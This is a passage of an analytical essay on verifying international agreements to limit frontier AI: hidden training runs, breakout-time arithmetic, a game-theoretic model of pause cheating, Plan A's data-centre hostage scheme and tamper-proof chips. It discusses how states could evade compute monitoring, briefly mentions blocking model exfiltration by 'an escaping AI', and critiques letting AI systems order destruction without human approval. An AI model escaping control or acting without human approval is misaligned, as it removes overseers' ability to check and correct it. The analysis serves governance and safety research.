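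Better technology does not necessarily help, because software that can detect a forbidden run from power and network readings can also infer a laboratory's schedule from them. Governments also have to consider what a rival's future software might extract from data they hand over today. Daley expects a vicious circle in which governments fear spying and restrict access, the restrictions leave doubt about compliance, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks. He compares this to the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, when Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, though neither figure was based on seismology. The treaty that followed did not cover underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspectors.

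His main remedy is what he calls filterability. Inspectors would learn only whether the country was complying, and the country could check what they had collected and kept. He also wants both sides to test monitoring methods together, against evasion scenarios agreed in advance, so that opponents cannot raise a new technical doubt each time a deal comes close. He hopes only to slow the circle, and he says it is conjecture whether filterability could work against a determined state.

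Scher and Thiergart suggest a technical form of the same idea, a tamper-proof processor beside each chip to confirm that the chip was doing its declared work without revealing the work itself. They thought one version could be ready to fit to existing chips in under two years. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on secure monitoring built into chips and still expected it to take two to five years.

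Until then, the MIRI draft depends on people with physical access. It bars inspectors from taking data out of a training site, and it allows military and intelligence data centres to have fewer foreign visitors and more automated checks. That concession may be necessary to get governments to sign, but it would make the signal weakest at the sites where a government could most easily hide a forbidden run.

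## How much warning an AI breakout would give

An agreement to limit AI would leave countries with chips, engineers and permitted models, and a government could use these to build a forbidden one. AI breakout time is the time a country would need to get from the capabilities an agreement permits to the dangerous ones it is meant to prevent. As in the Iranian case, other countries would have less warning than that, because they would not notice the attempt as soon as it began.

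A breakout has up to four stages. The government gathers chips, builds a site with enough power and cooling to run them, trains the model, and copies the model onto as many chips as its intended use requires. A government that already has a large data centre for lawful work can start with training.

### From chips to a trained model

Training is the easiest stage to calculate:

training time = total FLOP / (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

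Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that it achieves in practice. It is well below 100 per cent in large runs, partly because the chips have to wait for data from one another.

If each chip does 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of an H100, 16 chips at 50 per cent utilisation do 8 × 10^15. A run of 10^24 FLOP would then take 125 million seconds, or about four years. Scher and colleagues give two years for such a cluster, which implies twice that effective speed. A cluster of 100,000 such chips at 40 per cent utilisation does 4 × 10^19 operations a second and would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times larger, in about 29 days.

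| Chips, at 40% utilisation | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 300,000 | 2 hours | 10 days |

Satellites may start to miss data centres when they are as small as around 10,000 chips. A hidden site of that size could pass the lower limit in about three days but would need most of a year to reach the higher one.

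Nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model would take, so nobody can say which column matters. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that a unified national project could bring a training run of about 3 × 10^29 FLOP forward from the end of the decade to the end of 2027. If only a run that large were dangerous, 100,000 chips would need about 240 years to complete it. But if better algorithms cut the computing needed to a third each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, five years of progress would reduce the 240 years to about one, provided the hidden project obtained those algorithms.

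The largest clusters would be very hard to hide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that the most powerful one in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had hardware costing about $7 billion and needed about 300 megawatts of power. If the trend at that time continued, the leading cluster in June 2030 would use 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. A government that wanted to train a model on that scale would probably have to misuse a declared site.

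Building a site adds months to a breakout. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asked how much notice a country should give before withdrawing from an agreement. Finke considered a country outside the agreement that has enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt data centre was 12 months, and the fastest anyone had built a frontier site was about four. Finke therefore recommended four months' notice, but warned that construction could get faster.

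A breakout that starts with an empty field takes about 5 months at the fastest pace and 13 at the slower one, including a month of training. Other countries would have most of that time as warning only if they could recognise the construction as a violation. Where large data centres are lawful, the first sign of a violation might come during the training, when less than a month remains.

The formula leaves out failed runs, preliminary experiments and data preparation, so an inexperienced developer would take longer. A developer with a leading company's methods might take less time, especially if brief further training could make a permitted model dangerous.

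Copying and using the model would add very little warning time. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send in under half an hour. The cluster that trained the model can also run it. Unlike a second atomic bomb, which needs as much plutonium as the first, a second copy of the model needs only more chips to run on.

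### Why the last stretch may be the shortest

A country with uranium enriched to 60 per cent has little enrichment left to do to reach weapons grade, but having that uranium does not make its centrifuges enrich any faster. AI progress could shorten a breakout both by reducing the work that remains and by helping researchers do it faster.

*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026), includes this effect in a model of the period between two milestones: AI that automates machine-learning engineering, and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The model assumes that the same computing power produces research ten times as fast at the second milestone as at the first, and that a developer at full speed takes 18 months to get from one to the other. The first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half about 3. The developer has about 7 months left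 after a quarter of the scale and 1 month left after three quarters. An agreement that stopped both sides halfway would therefore give much less warning than it appears to.

The tenfold acceleration is an assumption, and forecasts of this period vary widely. Gan cites a set published in 2026 whose median estimates range from 9 to 18 months. The forecasters gave about a one-in-ten chance that the period would exceed their slow-case estimates, which range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* also considers the possibility that a shortage of computing would prevent any runaway acceleration, because researchers would have to wait for chips to test their ideas.

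A proposal published online in September 2026 models its response to this uncertainty on the Iran deal. It would set the limit at a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would still need two to three years to build dangerous AI, meaning AI that can improve itself without human help or help someone carry out a biological attack. The limit would stay there even if models well above it were harmless in themselves.

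The proposed breakout time of two to three years includes a margin for error. The true breakout time should be at least one year, so that slow institutions can respond. An estimate of three years could be too long by a factor of three and still meet that minimum, while the same error in a one-year estimate would leave only four months. The proposal describes the one-year minimum as somewhat arbitrary.

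Negotiators could lengthen the breakout time by lowering the permitted capability or allowing each developer fewer chips. They could also loosen one limit in exchange for tightening the other, as the Iran deal did with centrifuges and uranium stocks. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the body in charge would tighten one of the limits.

Existing models make a limit of this kind hard to introduce. The proposal estimates that fully self-improving AI is only one to two years away, so a breakout time of two to three years would require companies to delete their best models. It also estimates that openly published models, which nobody can recall, are only six to eight months behind the best ones. Deleting every model more advanced than these would therefore raise the breakout time to between 18 and 32 months. To be confident of a longer breakout time, governments would also have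 to restrict chips.

### How more chips shorten the warning

Gan mainly asks how long two rivals could keep up a pause if either might cheat. In Gan's scenario, a leader and a follower six months behind both freeze their models and continue with safety research. Their stock of chips keeps growing during the pause, and total computing power doubles every six months. Gan assumes that quadrupling computing power only doubles the pace of research, so a secret programme that starts a year into the pause does its own research twice as fast as one that starts at the beginning.

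The follower also learns from the leader, a process that Gan calls diffusion. This is rapid while the gap is wide and fades as the gap closes. If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed, it would catch a halted leader after

T = ln(1 + u) / δ

months, where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the initial speed of diffusion divided by that of the follower's own research. With δ at 13 per cent and u at 3.9, T is about 12 months, or twice the original lead.

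In Gan's full calibration, in which research accelerates, the follower also takes 12 months to catch up if it starts cheating when the pause begins. Diffusion supplies 81 per cent of its initial progress. The catch-up time falls to 8.61 months if cheating starts a year into the pause and 5.74 months if it starts after two years, even though the gap between the two countries' declared models has not changed. A rule that inspectors must detect cheating within a year would therefore become inadequate during the pause. If a secret programme began a year into the pause, inspectors could find it ten months later and still meet the rule, but the follower would already be ahead.

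Gan defines the response window as the catch-up time minus any delay in restarting the leader's programme. The window begins when the cheating does, so other countries can use only the time left after the cheating is detected.

To work out how long this window must be, Gan assigns a value to each outcome for a country: 2.5 if both countries keep to the pause, 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not respond in time, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it keeps to the pause while the other cheats. If a country detects cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. Cheating is then worth less on average than keeping to the pause if the chance of timely detection is at least 32 per cent.

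Monitoring detects cheating at random, at an average rate of m findings a month. For a window of w months, deterrence requires

m ≥ 0.383 / w

Monitoring that produces m findings a month lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, while cooperating instead of racing raises it by 1.5. Neither country will therefore accept more than 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556, findings a month. That rate is just enough to deter cheating at the critical window of 6.89 months. With a shorter window, the burden of monitoring strong enough to deter cheating outweighs what either country gains from the agreement.

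| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Findings a month needed to deter | Within the 0.0556 limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.0667 | No |

In this example, the countries could support the agreement until month 18.9. If they took two months to restart their programmes, they could support it only until month 10.9. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the limit to month 31.8, while doubling the cost would rule out an agreement from the start. A verified commitment by the follower to match the leader's safety research would extend the limit to month 25.5, because cooperation would then be safer and worth more.

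Closer rivals have less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. That is shorter than the critical window at the baseline cost, so no agreement could begin. At half the cost, the critical window falls to 3.45 months and an agreement becomes possible.

The monitoring in this example is designed to deter cheating, which takes far less monitoring than giving reliable warning. At the minimum level of monitoring, a follower that cheated anyway would have a 68 per cent chance of catching up before anyone noticed. To cut that chance to 10 per cent at the start of the pause, the two countries would need about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either would pay for.

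These dates are illustrative. Gan writes that the inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates, and that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The baseline also assumes milder risks of catastrophe than the takeoff scenario it is based on. With that scenario's risks, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

Another assumption is that being overtaken amounts to defeat. In the baseline, though, a leader that waits out a 36-month pause while the follower cheats still reaches the final milestone first. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust than the dates, because in every variation where the window started above zero, it was shorter after two years of growth in computing.

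### Plan A

Gan presents the model as a test for Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published in July 2026. The plan's six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group's *AI 2040* describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and restart in 2040.

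Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the plan, explains how the two countries would check on each other. They would jointly control the supply of new chips and trace existing ones through sales records and the size of the buildings that hold them. Nearly all chips would move to licensed data centres open to the other country's auditors. The monitoring equipment would take another one to two years to develop. Companies would continue training models, but only up to a capability ceiling, which both countries would raise at the same time.

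The plan estimates that this would account for 98.5 per cent of chips, and that a country that hid the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and a decisive advantage. The AI Futures Project gives a covert project less than a 10 per cent chance of both staying hidden and advancing fast enough, according to a passage that a reader quotes in the comments on the announcement.

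A decade is far longer than the training times calculated above. About 20 million AI chips exist now, and 1.5 per cent of them (300,000) could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about ten days if they were all in one place. The longer estimate depends on how much research superintelligence would require. In the scenario, a hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has about 200 million, so it can try far fewer ideas. The plan is also meant to get most of its progress from more chips rather than new algorithms, because a hidden project can copy an algorithm much more easily than it can acquire chips.

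This choice makes an open breakout more dangerous. Forethought calculates that under Plan A the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year at the start would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Companies would also have to publish their new algorithms, including those the plan's governing body considered too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could adopt all of them at once.

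Gan's timeline would be longer under Plan A. Gan assumes that computing power quadruples every year, but in the plan's scenario it multiplies by about 1.3 to 2 each year from 2034 to 2040. In the middle of that range, research capacity would take nearly five years to grow as much as it does in Gan's 18.9 months, and the planned pause lasts five years.

Two other differences would shorten the time. The United States and China would be much closer to equal by then, since algorithms would be public and China would have more than half as much computing as the United States. The pause would also come near the top of Gan's capability scale, where research is fastest, rather than at the bottom, as in Gan's example.

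Forethought's alternative is to ban new chips and chip factories first and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. That would stop the growth in computing that shortens the warning time. But software leaks to hidden projects more easily than chips do, and the resulting models might be harder to supervise. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer but leans towards restricting chips first, because governments could add chips later much more easily than they could destroy them.

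### If a country seized a data centre

A seized data centre can run as soon as its new operators have staff, electricity and access to the systems, without the delay that the board in 1946 expected after a seizure. If a dangerous model is already stored there, they have nothing left to produce. They can also send copies of it elsewhere, so retaking the building would not undo the loss.

If a seized site holds only permitted models, the country that seized it still has to train a dangerous one, which gives other countries some time to respond. The share-and-delay model used earlier for the strategic balance gives them much less time than it did for reactors. If four countries each hosted a quarter of the world's computing and one seized its share, the other three would have to start within about 19 days to overtake it by the end of the 29-day run described above, compared with 8 months in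 the plutonium example. This assumes that the three could combine their computing effectively, and that the first country could do nothing decisive with a dangerous model before they caught up.

Plan A would protect its data centres against the theft of models. Astral Codex Ten says that their connections would be so slow that sending a model out would take decades, and that guards would search everyone for storage devices. Even sending the 2-terabyte model out over ten years would require about 50,000 bits a second, roughly the speed of an old telephone modem. These measures would stop an employee or an escaping AI, but a government whose soldiers held the building could carry the disks out.

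A search found few proposals for placing data centres so that nobody gains by seizing them. The most developed is Plan A's, called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. As Forethought describes it, the United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the other country. If China detected an American violation, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the American data centres. The United States could do the same if it detected a Chinese violation.

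The 1946 balance gave every major power a plant to take over, whereas this one lets each side disable the other's. The United States would gain nothing by seizing its own data centres from the auditors, because the chips would soon stop. The arrangement might not stop China from seizing them, since China would be nearby and would already control the messages, so the chips would need to require American permission as well.

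Forethought doubts that the threat would work. Destruction would have to follow a violation within days at most, and by then the violator might have sent its model and methods elsewhere, disabled the remote shutdown, or landed troops to defend the site. A third country at the frontier would add another difficulty. If the United States could reach only some of Europe's data centres and China only the rest, neither could stop Europe alone.

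Forethought's greatest worry is that the injured country would choose not to carry out the threat. Both countries would lose their data centres, and stopping the violator from rebuilding would also mean destroying chip factories and much of the new robotic industry. China would have a particular reason to hesitate, because destroying the active data centres would leave it much further behind the United States. Under the plan, China would have somewhat more than half as much computing as the United States in 2040, but each country would also keep older chips in storage that the other could not threaten, and the United States would have a ten-to-one advantage in those.

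The plan also needs a way to decide whether a violation has occurred. A critique that shares its title, *AI 2040*, argues that the plan explains in detail how each side could destroy the other's computing but has almost no decision procedures. Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems might eventually order the destruction without human approval, which would remove both the delay and the temptation to back down. Baruch wanted punishment to be equally certain, but he did not propose letting a machine decide when it was due. If AI systems could order the destruction themselves, a false alarm could destroy most of the physical economy before anyone had checked it.

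The host countries would want a say too. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, when they are sovereign states with their own interests. He also doubts that making data centres easy to attack would make the world more stable. Schelling's objection to a disarmed world also applies here, because a country that expected its data centres to be destroyed would have a reason to attack first.

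### Chips that enforce an agreement

The chips themselves could restore some of the delay. In *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine secure processors like those Scher and Thiergart suggested, which could also stop a chip from doing forbidden work. They compare two main kinds of agreement.

In the first, chips only report. A country can stop complying at any moment, but the others see that the reports have stopped and can respond at once. In the second, chips enforce a set of rules that changes only when all or most of the member countries sign an update. To abandon the rules on its own, a government would have to manufacture new chips without the secure processor, which would give the others time to react. Aarne and Petrie add that governments could divide the supply chain so that no state or bloc could make advanced chips alone.

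The second design comes closest to what the board wanted in 1946, because a country that seized a data centre full of such chips could not use them for forbidden training. But a country might secretly learn to disable the processors. It could then use all its chips without restriction while its rivals could not, and it would keep its lead until they found a way to do the same. For this reason Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on reporting alone would probably be more stable.

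They make an exception for a world in which a short violation could be decisive. If reports arrive almost immediately, "short" would mean a matter of hours, and in April 2025 they did not consider such a world very plausible. Forethought estimates less than a day for the later years of Plan A. If that is right, reporting alone would be too slow, and the chips would have to enforce the rules themselves.

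Aarne and Petrie also consider operating licences, which would let each bloc of countries switch off much of the others' computing by refusing to renew permission. They do not expect countries to use this veto regularly. It is mainly meant to give countries that are falling behind some leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology. A simpler measure is a cap on each country's total data-centre computing, which would need only good tracking of the chip supply and would also stop the growth in computing that shortens the warning time Gan describes.

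This hardware would not control the chips that countries already own, so countries would have to retrofit or retire those chips. They would also have to trust the design, since a hidden flaw in the licensing system could let one bloc shut down another's chips at will. Finke assumes the more pessimistic case, in which countries cannot halt one another's development and comply mainly to protect their reputations.

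Sabotage needs no agreement or special chips. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, each major power warns its rivals that it will sabotage any AI project that threatens its security, which deters them from starting one. Aarne and Petrie describe their mutual veto as a less explosive version of the same logic. A cyberattack or an air strike can take much less time than diplomacy, so a month of warning might be enough for a government that had prepared one in advance. But the government would have to know which data centre to attack, and to act before the model was moved elsewhere. It would also risk retaliation, and the target might speed up its work in response, as Iran did after the power failure at Natanz in 2021.
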